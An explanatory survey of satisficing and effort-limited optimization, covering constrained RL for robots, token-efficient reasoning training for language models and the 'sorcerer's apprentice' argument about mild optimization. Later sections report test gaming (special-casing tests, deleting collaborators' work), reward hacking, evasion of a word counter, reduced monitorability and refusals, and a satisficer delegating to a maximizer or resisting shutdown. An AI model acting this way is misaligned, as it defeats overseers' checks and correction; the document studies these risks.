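| Penalty 0.0003 | +0.13 m/s | 333 W |
| Penalty 0.0001 | +0.26 m/s | 808 W |
| Learned multiplier | +0.05 m/s | 143 W |

With the largest penalty, the robot stood still. With the other penalties it ran too fast, even though the reward stopped increasing at 0.5 m/s. On rough ground, extra speed makes the robot less likely to drop momentarily below that target, so an agent that maximizes a capped reward still uses extra effort to keep a margin of safety. Removing the cap made the excess much worse. At the three smaller penalties, the robot then ran the whole course before time was up, averaging about 1.25 m/s and using between 775 and 1,656 W.

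Training with the learned multiplier found an efficient gait, but not the most efficient one. The robot used 127 W with a target of 0.1 m/s but only 90 W with a target of 0.3 m/s, and the 90 W gait would also have met the lower target.

### A separate multiplier for each state

A robot can average 0.5 m/s by alternating between sprinting and standing still. Bohez and colleagues prevent this by requiring the expected future reward to reach the bound from every state the robot visits. A neural network learns a separate λ for each state. This requirement resembles Charnes and Kirby's conditional constraint, while a bound on the overall average resembles their total constraint. Learning separate λs also made training steadier. With a single λ, the robot swung between moving too slowly and using too much power, because each change in λ affected its behaviour in every state.

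A conditional constraint can be impossible to satisfy in some states. For example, a pendulum that is still hanging down can't get the reward for being upright, whatever the motor does. The researchers suggest a lower bound for such states, which the designer would have to choose.

They also trained one policy to follow any target speed from 0 to 0.5 m/s. At 0.5 m/s the robot used 361 W, two and a half times as much as the robot trained for that speed alone. At 0.6 m/s, just outside the training range, it used 774 W and was still 0.04 m/s too slow. The policy had learned to speed up by taking longer strides, and at 0.6 m/s the robot's legs began to collide. The method did not warn the user that the bound no longer held.

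In their test on a real robot arm, the bound did apply to a quantity that was either 1 or 0. The arm had to move a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera 95 percent of the time. The cube counted as visible when the camera detected at least one of its markers. An average of 95 percent would allow the arm to hide the cube for 1.5 seconds of each 30-second run, or for all of one run in twenty. The trained arm moved around the obstacles, turned its wrist towards the camera, and came to rest with a single marker showing between two objects.

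### Limiting the energy instead

Huang and colleagues swapped the objective and the constraint, so their humanoid maximizes reward within an energy limit. For walking at 0.1 m/s, the limit was 60 joules in 24 seconds, an average of 2.5 W. They also used a learned multiplier. The robot walked with straighter knees, lighter steps and less shaking. On the real robot, their method used less than half as much energy as standard reinforcement learning and about a sixth as much as a controller that plans with a model of the body.

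An agent required to succeed with a given probability may use unlimited effort when its task becomes difficult. An energy limit prevents this, but it doesn't ensure success, and the robot still tries to maximize its reward within the limit. The researchers minimized energy use themselves by searching for the limit step by step, so they could stop when the walking got worse.

### Learning a probability of success

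A designer may care directly about the probability that a robot reaches its goal without entering an unsafe area. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) presents a method for training robots to do this at up to 57 percent lower cost than earlier methods, with similar success rates. The method assumes that actions have predictable results, whereas the method of Pan and colleagues, introduced earlier with the warehouse vehicle, allows for chance.

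Under a fixed policy, the probability of success from one state is the average of the probabilities from the states that may come next. A relation of this kind is called a Bellman equation, and it lets a program pass information backwards from the goal, one step at a time. Pan and colleagues use a modified version. With their signs reversed and their scale simplified, it gives each state a score u:

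- u = 1 in the goal area.
- u = −1 in the unsafe area.
- Elsewhere, u is the larger of −d and γ × (average u of the next states).

The designer chooses d, a positive number that can vary between states, for example with the distance to the goal. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The researchers prove that these rules determine u uniquely and that a positive u is never higher than the true probability of success. They call such a lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate. If u is at least 0.5 in a given state, the policy succeeds from that state at least half the time.

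The term d is meant to help the robot learn. In a simpler equation without it, every score outside the goal stays at zero until the robot first reaches the goal by chance. After equal training, a simulated hopping robot succeeded in 32 percent of runs with the simpler equation and 94 percent with the equation that includes d.

### Why discounting makes slow success look like failure

The discount factor γ multiplies the score once per step, so a success that takes T steps counts as only γ^T. The experiments used γ = 0.999. A robot certain to succeed in 100 steps then scores 0.90, but one certain to succeed in 1,000 steps scores 0.37 and appears to miss a requirement of 0.5. It would have to finish faster to pass, even though the task has no deadline.

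Pan and colleagues correct this by training another network to predict the average of γ^T over successful runs only, then dividing the score by that prediction. Suppose a robot succeeds with probability 0.8, always after 1,000 steps, when γ^T is about 0.37. Otherwise it wanders harmlessly and scores about zero. Its overall score is 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29, and dividing by 0.37 recovers the 0.8. Without the correction, the trained robots had higher costs.

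The robots train on the corrected score, which is no longer a proven lower bound, as the researchers acknowledge. The theorem covers only the uncorrected score. The correction also magnifies errors because it divides by a small number. In this example, an error of 0.05 in the score becomes about 0.14.

The corrected score is still cautious in another way, because it counts a collision as −1 instead of 0. If a robot's next step reaches the goal with probability 0.75 and the unsafe area with probability 0.25, its corrected score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In this case, the robot needs a true success probability of 0.75 to meet a requirement of 0.5. This may partly explain why the trained robots succeeded so much more often than required.

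### How the method compares

Pan and colleagues tested their method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on two robots with random errors in their movements. The table gives the average cost over all runs, successful or not.

| Method | Hopping robot | Running robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 43 | 43 |
| Cost limit enforced in every run (Sauté) | 57 | 51 |
| So and colleagues | 65 | 71 |
| Limit on average cost in the worst runs (CPPO) | 69 | 57 |
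| Limit on average cost (RESPO) | 73 | 82 |
| Fixed penalty | 107 | 122 |

Their method also had the highest success rates. Agents trained with Sauté and CPPO kept their costs fairly low partly by staying somewhere safe instead of finishing the task.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The researchers set the other methods' cost limits to the average cost their own method had achieved, which is hard for a weaker method to meet, and they tested the fixed penalty with only one weight. However, So and colleagues' method still did worse on these two robots even with twice as much training.

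The required probability of success, p, gave the designer little control. With p = 0, the hopping robot hardly moved, which is correct when no success is required. With p from 0.1 to 0.7, it succeeded often with moderate effort. Changing p within that range had little effect, so a designer could not have used it to save energy by accepting 30 percent success.

### When the required probability is out of reach

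Where no policy can succeed with probability p, the robot should maximize its probability of success and ignore effort. The best achievable probability is unknown during training, so the program uses the current policy's estimated probability of success instead. It therefore treats p as unreachable from a state until the estimate for that state reaches p. At first this applies to nearly every state, which is useful because the robot learns the task before it starts to reduce effort.

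The rule is more worrying when a trained robot meets a real obstacle. Suppose p is 0.5 and a fallen shelf partly blocks the warehouse aisle. The vehicle can try to squeeze past, which takes 3 units of effort and has a 0.48 probability of success, or make a long series of detours, which takes 100 units and has a 0.49 probability. Neither reaches 0.5, so the rule selects the detours because they are more likely to succeed. If the shelf had fallen slightly differently and squeezing past had a 0.50 probability of success, the vehicle would squeeze past instead, so a difference of two percentage points changes its effort more than thirtyfold.

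This brings back extreme-seeking in the situations where the task is hardest. The success-constrained agent already accepted any cost needed to reach p, and under this rule it also accepts any cost when it can't reach p. Collisions still count as failures, but the robot no longer has any reason to avoid harms that the designer included in the cost. This hardly matters for a simulated robot whose cost is mainly motor effort and whose runs end after a fixed time, but it would matter for an agent that could keep acquiring resources.

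Bohez and colleagues used the safeguard suggested earlier for the Mars planner, a maximum for λ, though they added it to keep training stable. Their maximum was very high, but a designer could choose a lower one.

### A guarantee from a limited number of samples

None of these training methods guarantees that the finished policy meets its requirement. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a related problem, in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping its total cost within a budget with a required probability.

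Their first algorithm tracks how much of the budget remains. The probability of exceeding the budget from a given state, remaining budget and time is the average of that probability over the possible next states, so it satisfies another Bellman equation. The algorithm estimates the chances of the next states by sampling every action in every state, then assumes the worst chances that are reasonably consistent with the samples. The resulting bound holds simultaneously for all the policies the algorithm considers, including one it picks because it looked good in the data. This avoids the problem of the optimizer that tries 100 weak beam designs until one happens to pass.

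With a confidence that the designer chooses, the policy returned by the algorithm meets the real constraint. Its reward is also within a small error ε of the best policy that meets the constraint with a margin ρ to spare, apart from any error in the planning step. For S states and A actions, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to

S × A × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)].

Halving both ε and ρ therefore takes four times as many samples. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm of this kind can do much better in the worst case.

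The algorithm requires a finite list of states, actions that may each lead to only a few next states, and a planner for a problem that is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. A walking robot doesn't meet these conditions. The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of excessive line overloads had to stay below 15 percent. With 5,000 samples for each action in each state, it found the best policy in all 60 trials. A standard method that limits the average overload returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples, though with unlimited data its reward would have been only 0.2 percent lower.

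When the algorithm can't certify any policy, it returns "UNRESOLVED". That leaves the decision to a person, which seems a better default than maximizing the probability of success regardless of cost.

Their second algorithm learns from whole runs, without estimating the probability of each next state. It isn't guaranteed to find a policy close to the best, but it tests the finished policy on fresh runs and accepts it only if it passes. Suppose the designer permits overspending in 5 percent of runs, sets ρ to one percentage point, and wants 95 percent confidence. Their formula then requires about 74,000 test runs, and the policy passes if it overspends in at most 4.5 percent of them.

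For rarer failures, a simpler test is to require about 3,000 runs without a failure, which shows with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. But a policy with a true failure rate of 0.09 percent, which is within the limit, has only about a 7 percent chance of passing. To be likely to pass, a policy must fail much less often than the limit allows. Minimizing cost removes that margin unless the designer trains the policy to a stricter requirement than the one it will be tested on.

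## Language models trained to answer correctly in few tokens

A language model's effort is usually measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This makes them better at mathematics and programming, but the reasoning for one hard question can take tens of thousands of tokens.

Longer answers cost more money because the model runs its network again for each token it produces. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, point out that part of the computation grows with the square of the length, and that long answers take up memory, so the same computers can serve fewer users. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes token use as a primary consideration for many users of coding agents.

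Much of the text in a language model's answers is unnecessary. *ExpThink* (2026) tracked a model through early training. The shortest correct answer the model had produced to each question soon averaged about 1,000 tokens, while its typical answer still took about 6,300.

### Lowering the budget while the answers stay correct

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, fix the probability of success and minimize length. For each question q, their method, PALU (performance-aware length update), tries to

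minimize L, subject to R(θ, L, q) ≥ C.

L is the length budget, the number of tokens after which the program cuts off the answer. R is the pass rate, the probability that a model with parameters θ answers correctly within that budget, and C is the required probability.

A learned multiplier, like the one used for the robots, would need careful tuning here. Gao and colleagues replace it with a rule that has only two settings, which they compare to bang-bang control:

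1. Start every question with the maximum budget, 16,000 tokens.
2. Have the model write eight answers and let an automatic grader mark them. An answer that runs out of budget before it reaches a result counts as wrong.
3. Adjust the model to make the correct answers more likely.
4. When the question comes up again, look at its pass rate from the last round. If the rate was at least C, lower the budget by the gap between the longest correct answer and a chosen quantile of the correct answers' lengths. If the rate was below C, reset the budget to 16,000.

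In the main experiment, C was 0.8 and the quantile was the median. With eight answers, at least seven must be correct for the budget to fall. Suppose seven are correct, with lengths from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens in steps of 500. The median is 3,500, so the gap is 1,500, and a budget of 5,000 falls to 3,500. If the model then answered as before, only four of the eight answers would pass, and the budget would jump back to 16,000. But the model also trains on that round, and only the four short answers earn a reward, so it still learns to write less.

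This works only if correct answers vary in length. In the models that Gao and colleagues checked, the longest correct answer to a question was two to three times as long as the shortest. They acknowledge that if all the answers had the same length, lowering the budget by one token could reduce accuracy from 1 to 0.

The required pass rate controls only the budget. Step 3 always rewards correct answers, so the model is not trained to stop improving at an 80 percent pass rate. If the model fails a question too often, that question keeps the full budget of 16,000 tokens, and training on it aims only at accuracy. Pan and colleagues' robots also maximized success when they could not meet the requirement, but here the maximum budget limits how many tokens the model can use.

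### What PALU achieved

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 12,000 mathematics problems, which took about 1,100 hours of processor time. They compared it with other shortened versions of the same model on five sets of test questions:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.6% | 10,280 |
| PALU | 56.2% | 3,537 |
| Training in stages to decide when to reason (AutoThink) | 55.7% | 4,893 |
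| Penalty that adapts to each question (ALP) | 53.4% | 3,979 |
| Token limit that falls in stages (ThinkPrune) | 51.2% | 4,877 |
| Target length stated in the prompt (L1-Max) | 48.5% | 3,215 |
| Penalty for missing a target length (ShorterBetter) | 41.1% | 2,211 |
| Removing tokens from the reasoning (TokenSkip) | 30.9% | 1,697 |

PALU shortened the answers by 65 percent and raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, a relative gain of about 15 percent. Accuracy rose on four of the five tests and fell from 26.0 to 24.2 percent on the fifth.

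It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from brevity. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same problems without a shrinking budget, and that training alone may have helped. Shorter reasoning can raise accuracy by letting the model finish within the token limit. On one contest problem, the original model exceeded the test's 32,000-token limit without answering, while the PALU model solved it.

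C applies to the training questions, so a designer also can't treat it as the model's reliability in use. The model trained with C = 0.8 was right 40 percent of the time on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problems.

Gao and colleagues systematically varied only the size of the budget cuts. Basing the cuts on the gap to the median shortened answers fastest but slightly lowered accuracy, while using the gap to the 80th or 90th percentile was steadier but slower. They also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters and added logic and science questions. Two methods with a fixed target of 8,000 tokens failed to shorten the smallest model's science answers, which already averaged about 6,500. PALU shortened them because it sets a budget for each question.

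### Fixing the number of tokens instead

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, swap the objective and the constraint, as the researchers with the energy-limited humanoid did. Their model must

maximize E[reward], subject to E[length] ≤ B.

As with that humanoid, a learned multiplier λ enforces the limit, here by putting a price on tokens.

The first version penalized length in proportion to (length − B)/B, where B is the token budget. Answers under the budget were therefore rewarded for being even shorter, and early in training the model collapsed into extremely short, useless answers. Penalizing only the tokens above B solved this. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens and one of 1,900 both receive no length penalty. This replaces minimization with a limit on length, much as Simon suggested giving every part of a payoff its own aspiration level.

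The formula also limits λ, the weight on the length penalty. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens exceeds the budget by 100 percent. At λ = 1.5 it would score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 for a short wrong answer, and the model would learn to give short wrong answers. The formula prevents this by capping λ at 1 in this case.

The budget gives the designer fairly smooth control over a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

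| Budget in training | Average accuracy | Average tokens in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The test answers exceed the token budget B because B limits only the average answer length on the training questions. An operator with a hard token limit would have to set B below it.

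*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same method. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by 63 percent and gained 0.8 points of accuracy. The multiplier peaked after about 150 training steps and was close to zero by step 450, when nearly all answers met the target and little pressure to shorten them remained. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters lost accuracy as its answers got shorter. A target of 12,000 tokens cut their length by 26 percent and accuracy by 1 point, and a target of 8,000 cut them by 38 percent and 5.5 points. Compared with a fixed penalty, adjusting the penalty during training raised the smaller model's accuracy by 2.4 points but made almost no difference to the stronger model with the 8,000-token target.

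### Most researchers set a price or a limit

*Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical method as a reward for correctness minus a penalty for length, which trades success against effort instead of requiring a probability of success. The paper criticizes this method for penalizing an essential step as much as a repetition. Its own penalty is smaller for steps that another copy of the model rates as important.

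Discounting is another way to penalize long answers. It made slow robots look unsuccessful, but it can be useful with a language model. Ayoub and colleagues prove that if the discount is weak enough, the best policy gives the shortest answers of any policy with the highest accuracy. A stronger discount can lower accuracy. Suppose one way of answering always succeeds in 5,000 tokens and another succeeds 70 percent of the time in 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, they score 0.61 and 0.63, so training favors the less reliable one. With a factor of 0.99999, they score 0.95 and 0.69, so training favors the one that always succeeds.

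The simplest limit is to cut every answer off at the same length and give unfinished answers no reward. Earlier researchers had found that this lowers accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to the training algorithm rather than the cut-off. For example, early in training, the model learned nothing from nearly half of the questions because all sixteen answers failed, mostly by running too long. After fixing such problems, they shortened answers by more than 70 percent with the same simple cut-off and exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods. More elaborate penalties then only changed the balance between length and accuracy.

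Work from 2026 mostly refines length penalties and token limits. *HMPO* (2026) rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, because a simple length penalty encourages short wrong answers. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the longer and shorter halves of a model's answers to each question and rewards the half that is more accurate. The models released with *StartLux-Decision* (2026) were trained with a length penalty that starts at 3,072 tokens.

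Few published papers set an explicit required pass rate as PALU does, probably in part because operators know what they can spend on an answer but not what pass rate a model can reach on each question. A penalty also adds only one term to the reward, while a required pass rate needs a separate estimate for every question. Researchers also have little reason to change the form of the penalty if the training algorithm matters more.

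### The hard questions lose most

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a larger one on hard questions. The table compares accuracy before and after shortening on an easier and a harder mathematics test:

| Method | Easier test | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| PALU | 82.1% → 85.3% | 28.5% → 40.0% |
| L1-Max | 82.1% → 83.5% | 28.5% → 21.7% |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 85.9% → 85.6% | 38.8% → 34.8% |
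| LEASH, larger model, target 8,000 | 93.8% → 91.1% | 80.8% → 76.6% |

A model that must use fewer tokens loses the least accuracy for each token it saves if it gives up on questions that need long reasoning and that it may get wrong anyway. The hedger in the previous example dropped the most expensive outcomes for the same reason. PALU probably avoids this because it keeps the full token budget for any question whose pass rate is below the required level.

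LACONIC's training cut every answer off at 4,000 tokens. A model trained with the same cut-off but no penalty on tokens scored lower than LACONIC on AIME, at 29.6 percent, so the penalty doesn't seem to be what hurt accuracy.

The losses are smaller on unfamiliar subjects. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, then tested it on general knowledge, science and logic. It scored 31.7 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for a model trained the ordinary way, and used 44 percent fewer tokens.

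Shortening a model's output too much eventually makes it less accurate. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) finds that accuracy stays at or above 90 percent of its original level over a wide range of compression, then falls sharply. Accuracy is more fragile in mathematics than on general questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed whenever the compression training ran too long. The loss spread across subjects because the learned brevity did too.

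Limiting an agent's tokens after training also reduces its accuracy. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found that tightening the token cap on coding agents reduced the share of tasks they solved from 82.4 to 63.0 percent. Telling the agents their budget helped no more than adding an uninformative sentence.

### Tokens as a measure of effort

Token counts leave out some of the effort, such as the time a coding agent spends waiting for a test suite to run, which uses few tokens. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), agents wrote tests for existing programs and could run and repair them before finishing. When the agents had 60 seconds, 10.5 percent of their Java tests passed; when they had 600 seconds, 92.4 percent passed. Some agents used hardly any more tokens with 600 seconds than with 300.

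Using fewer tokens per answer doesn't necessarily reduce total computation, because an operator can use the saved computation to generate more answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues had their model, which was trained to give shorter answers, write many answers in parallel. This raised accuracy by 27 percent over the original model in the same waiting time.

Word counts can be easier to cheat than token counts. When MacDermott and colleagues penalized the number of words in the reasoning, their models learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because a simple counter relies on spaces between words and Chinese has none. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites this result. Counting tokens prevents this, but it still rewards the model for leaving out anything the grader doesn't check.

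### Checking, admitting ignorance and refusing

Li and colleagues counted words such as "recheck" and "wait" in a model's answers to AIME problems. During training, the count fell 61 percent, from 9.4 to 3.7 per answer. But the answers also became 63 percent shorter, so the model used these words about as often relative to length as before. The count of words that mark planning, such as "first" and "step", fell 70 percent.

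It is harder to tell whether the lost checks mattered. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) finds that length penalties discourage the logical connecting words that accuracy training encourages, which narrows the range of approaches a model tries. But *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that shortening a model's reasoning hardly changed how many contest problems it solved when allowed up to 128 tries at each. *Re²* (2026) reports that, for a given problem, shorter answers tend to be more accurate. A model may write more because it is stuck, however, so this doesn't prove that brevity helps.

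Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, seems to have received less attention than accuracy itself. The closest evidence is from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), who measured how often models recognize questions that have no answer in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*. The rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 51 to 35 percent after training with L1 to shorten its output. An 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly, from 76 to 79 percent.

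L1 training also reduced the larger model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 69 to 59 percent. Neither the cost nor the definition of success included refusals, so nothing in the training protected them. The loss isn't inevitable, because other methods changed refusals much less and a few improved them. Zeng and colleagues also built a method that takes safety into account, but it shortened reasoning by only 19 percent.

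### Can people still follow the reasoning?

Researchers read chains of thought to find out why a model gave an answer and to catch unwanted behaviour. Lewis-Lim and colleagues shortened the chains of thought of three models in several ways and tested the shortened chains for both uses.

One test measured how much a model's reasoning on one question helped another model predict its answer to a similar question. Shortened reasoning helped less in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the models that produced it had become less consistent. One model originally diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level. After its reasoning was shortened, it still named glucose as the main factor, but it diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of its answers on patients with normal glucose.

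Shortening the reasoning did less harm to the second use. When models were given hints about what the user wanted to hear, a monitor that read only the reasoning could still detect the hint's influence in text up to 70 percent shorter. Misleading hints in medical questions became harder to detect under the tightest budget. When one model's answers followed the hint, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored it in 40 percent of cases, up from 6 percent. The loss depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning rather than on its final length.

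These experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and questions with short answers. Long tasks with tools could turn out differently.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

In all these methods, success means an automatic grader accepts the result. For mathematics, the grader usually compares the final answer with a stored one, so a lucky guess counts as much as a proof. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning to stop the model from skipping straight to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model was trained by a standard method on questions about sound recordings, and its responses shrank almost to nothing because answers without reasoning also earned the reward.

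For programs, the grader is a test suite. *SWE-Shift* (2026) placed coding agents in projects that other people were changing at the same time. Some agents passed the original tests while deleting their collaborators' valid work or relying on outdated information. A lack of tokens doesn't explain most of these failures, since raising the budget from 4 million to 16 million tokens improved scores by less than 0.3 percentage points and left them below 12 percent.

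Pressure for brevity may still encourage cheating. Suppose an agent can repair a bug properly in 6,000 tokens, or in 800 tokens write a special case that returns whatever the tests expect, and both pass equally often. Training that rewards only passing favours neither. Any penalty on tokens favours the special case, and a budget between 800 and 6,000 tokens makes it the only option that passes. For the same reason, a cost minimizer would choose the courier who ran red lights.

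A penalty on tokens could also reduce cheating. It discourages some cheats because they take a long search to find. Where the grader is a model trained on human preferences, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes padding and other tricks of style as the most common form of cheating, and the penalty directly discourages padding.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of brevity on cheating. The nearest evidence is about whether cheating stays visible. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) finds that prompts that openly describe a way to cheat still describe it openly when shortened to less than half their original length. But those prompts are instructions to a model, not the model's own reasoning. A direct test would train two copies of the same model against the same weak grader, one with pressure to be brief and one without,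 then compare them on a stricter test that neither had trained on.

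## The cauldron: would a powerful agent stop at 95 percent?

A coding agent in training is finished once the test suite has run. An agent that acts in the world without a grader has to judge for itself whether its task is done, and it can always doubt its own judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, illustrated the problem with the broomstick from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron.

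### Why the broomstick keeps pouring

In the version on Arbital, the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The broomstick maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full enough in time. The goal therefore may not have a natural end, even though a few buckets should be enough to earn the maximum utility.

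That probability never reaches 1, because the broomstick's camera may be faulty or its memory of a full cauldron may be corrupt. Another bucket helps in the unlikely case that the cauldron isn't full, and nothing in the utility function counts against it. Suppose ten buckets leave a 4 percent chance of failure, and each further round of pouring and checking cuts that chance by nine tenths. The probability of success rises from 0.96 to 0.996, then to 0.9996, and so on. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so there is always a better policy that takes more effort. The deadline ends the pouring at 1 p.m. but doesn't limit what the broomstick may do before then.

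The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. Making extra paperclips would count as a failure, but the AI may have hallucinated the paperclips or misremembered making them, so it can always count again and build more computing equipment to make the count more reliable. The limit therefore only moves the AI's effort from production to checking. *Superintelligence 12*, an online guide to the relevant chapter, gives a version with only ten paperclips.

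Both arguments assume that more effort always makes success more likely. That assumption may be false while people can still stop the agent, because a flooded workshop would alarm them. In the cartoon, Mickey tries to destroy the broomstick, but it repairs itself and keeps pouring.

### A rule with an end

The proposed rule is to carry out a policy that has at least a 95 percent probability of filling the cauldron to at least 90 percent. The 90 percent fill level was already in the utility function and didn't stop the pouring. The rule adds the 95 percent threshold, which applies to the policy. A maximizer ranks a success probability of 0.9996 above 0.996, and 0.996 above 0.96. Under the new rule, all three policies are acceptable and none is better than another, so there is no longer an endless sequence of better policies.

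A required probability also excludes some gambles that a required average would allow. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a satisficer that needs an expected output of nine paperclips. It meets that requirement once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. As a reader pointed out, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ would also meet it.

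The rule still permits flooding the workshop. Yudkowsky adds that the broomstick could also fill the cauldron and then destroy the world after 1 p.m., because the rule doesn't limit its impact. A subprocess might also still optimize without limit, for example by improving memory efficiency as far as possible.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists "mild optimization", or stopping once a goal is achieved well enough, as an open problem. It also says that, in the long term, a solution is unsatisfactory if it works only because the system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy.

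### Adding the least effort

Many people imagine a satisficer as an agent that makes the least effort it can and disturbs the world no more than it must. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) that the usual definitions require neither. A reader with the username Vaniver replied with a formula that does:

minimize n(x), subject to u(x) > u₀.

Here u(x) measures how good a solution x is, u₀ is the threshold, and n(x) measures effort and harmful side effects. If u is the probability of success and u₀ is the required probability, this is essentially the success-constrained agent. Vaniver's example is an agent that controls the light in a room. It considers adjusting the curtains early in its search, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it will almost certainly never get to that option.

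The table applies the formula to the cauldron, with invented numbers and a required probability of 0.95.

| Plan | Broomstick's own effort | All the effort it causes | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry ten buckets | 10 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Carry twenty buckets | 20 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Flood the workshop | 300 | 300 | 0.9999 |
| Build a second broomstick that maximizes the probability | 4 | over 1,000,000 | 0.9999 |

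All four plans meet the threshold. If the broomstick minimizes all the effort it causes, it carries ten buckets and stops, so the repair works as intended.

### Handing the task to a maximizer

If the broomstick counts only its own effort, the plan that takes the least effort is to build the second broomstick. Stuart Armstrong had argued that satisficers might do something like this. A maximizer achieves, on average, at least as much utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, so a satisficer can reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. This may be easier than working out a complicated strategy. In the discussion of his post, one reader thought the more likely danger was a satisficer that builds a maximizing "minion" to gather resources, which then carries on after the satisficer is satisfied. Building a minion is one of many acceptable options for an agent with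 only a threshold, but an agent that minimizes its own effort would prefer it.

Another reader described a game show in which a satisficer would have to turn itself into a maximizer. The contestant needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss, so that she will refuse the offer and raise her expected prize to 9.

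This happens because she judges each offer separately. If she chose a complete policy before the toss, she could decide to refuse the first offer without becoming a maximizer. A success-constrained agent chooses complete policies, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself to avoid this problem.

The agent might still delegate to save effort. The designer could prevent this by counting all the effort the agent causes, which makes the second broomstick the highest-effort plan in the table. The agent then has to predict what its helper will do, including after the deadline, and the designer has to decide whose effort counts. If the broomstick asks a plumber to open a tap, the plumber's work should probably count, but it is less clear whether the work of laying the pipes should. The definition has to be broad enough to cover every kind of helper, but not so broad that asking anyone for help seems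 to take too much effort.

Stuart Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless there are exceptionally good rules against every variant of this trick. That seems too strong for an agent that counts delegated effort correctly. But if the count misses some delegated effort, an agent that minimizes effort has a reason to delegate in the ways that aren't counted.

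### Spending without limit to save effort

The broomstick has a reason to stop improving its chances once it reaches the required probability, but no similar reason to stop reducing its effort. It might spend years of computing time looking for a way to carry one fewer bucket.

Counting the effort of thinking and measuring prevents this, at least in theory. The policy "carry ten buckets without further thought" meets the required probability of success and takes 10 units of effort. A policy that always uses 11 units looking for an easier plan is worse, whatever it finds. As long as effort can't be negative, the best policy uses at most 10 units on average, including planning.

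Measuring the cost more accurately doesn't lower it either. If the broomstick expects a plan to cost 10, becoming surer of that estimate leaves the expected cost at 10. If the designer instead asked it to maximize the probability of a low cost, certainty would matter and the endless checking would return.

The limit of 10 assumes that the cost measures only the agent's efforts. If it measures all disturbance in the workshop, the broomstick could reduce it by locking everyone out. The next example takes up this problem. The planner also has to start planning before it can determine how much planning is worthwhile. A search routine that runs until it proves which plan has the lowest cost would be the kind of unlimited subprocess Yudkowsky warned about.

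One reader of Stuart Armstrong's 2015 post suggested stopping the search after a fixed number of steps, or when improvement becomes too slow, but noted that such a satisficer is still an optimizer with a different stopping condition. A designer could also follow Simon and accept any plan with a cost of at most 15, which seems worthwhile even if the plan uses a few more buckets than necessary.

### A hand on the switch

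The success probabilities in the table assume that nobody interferes. If someone switches the broomstick off before it finishes, the task fails. If the probability of this is q, carrying ten buckets succeeds with probability 0.96 × (1 − q).

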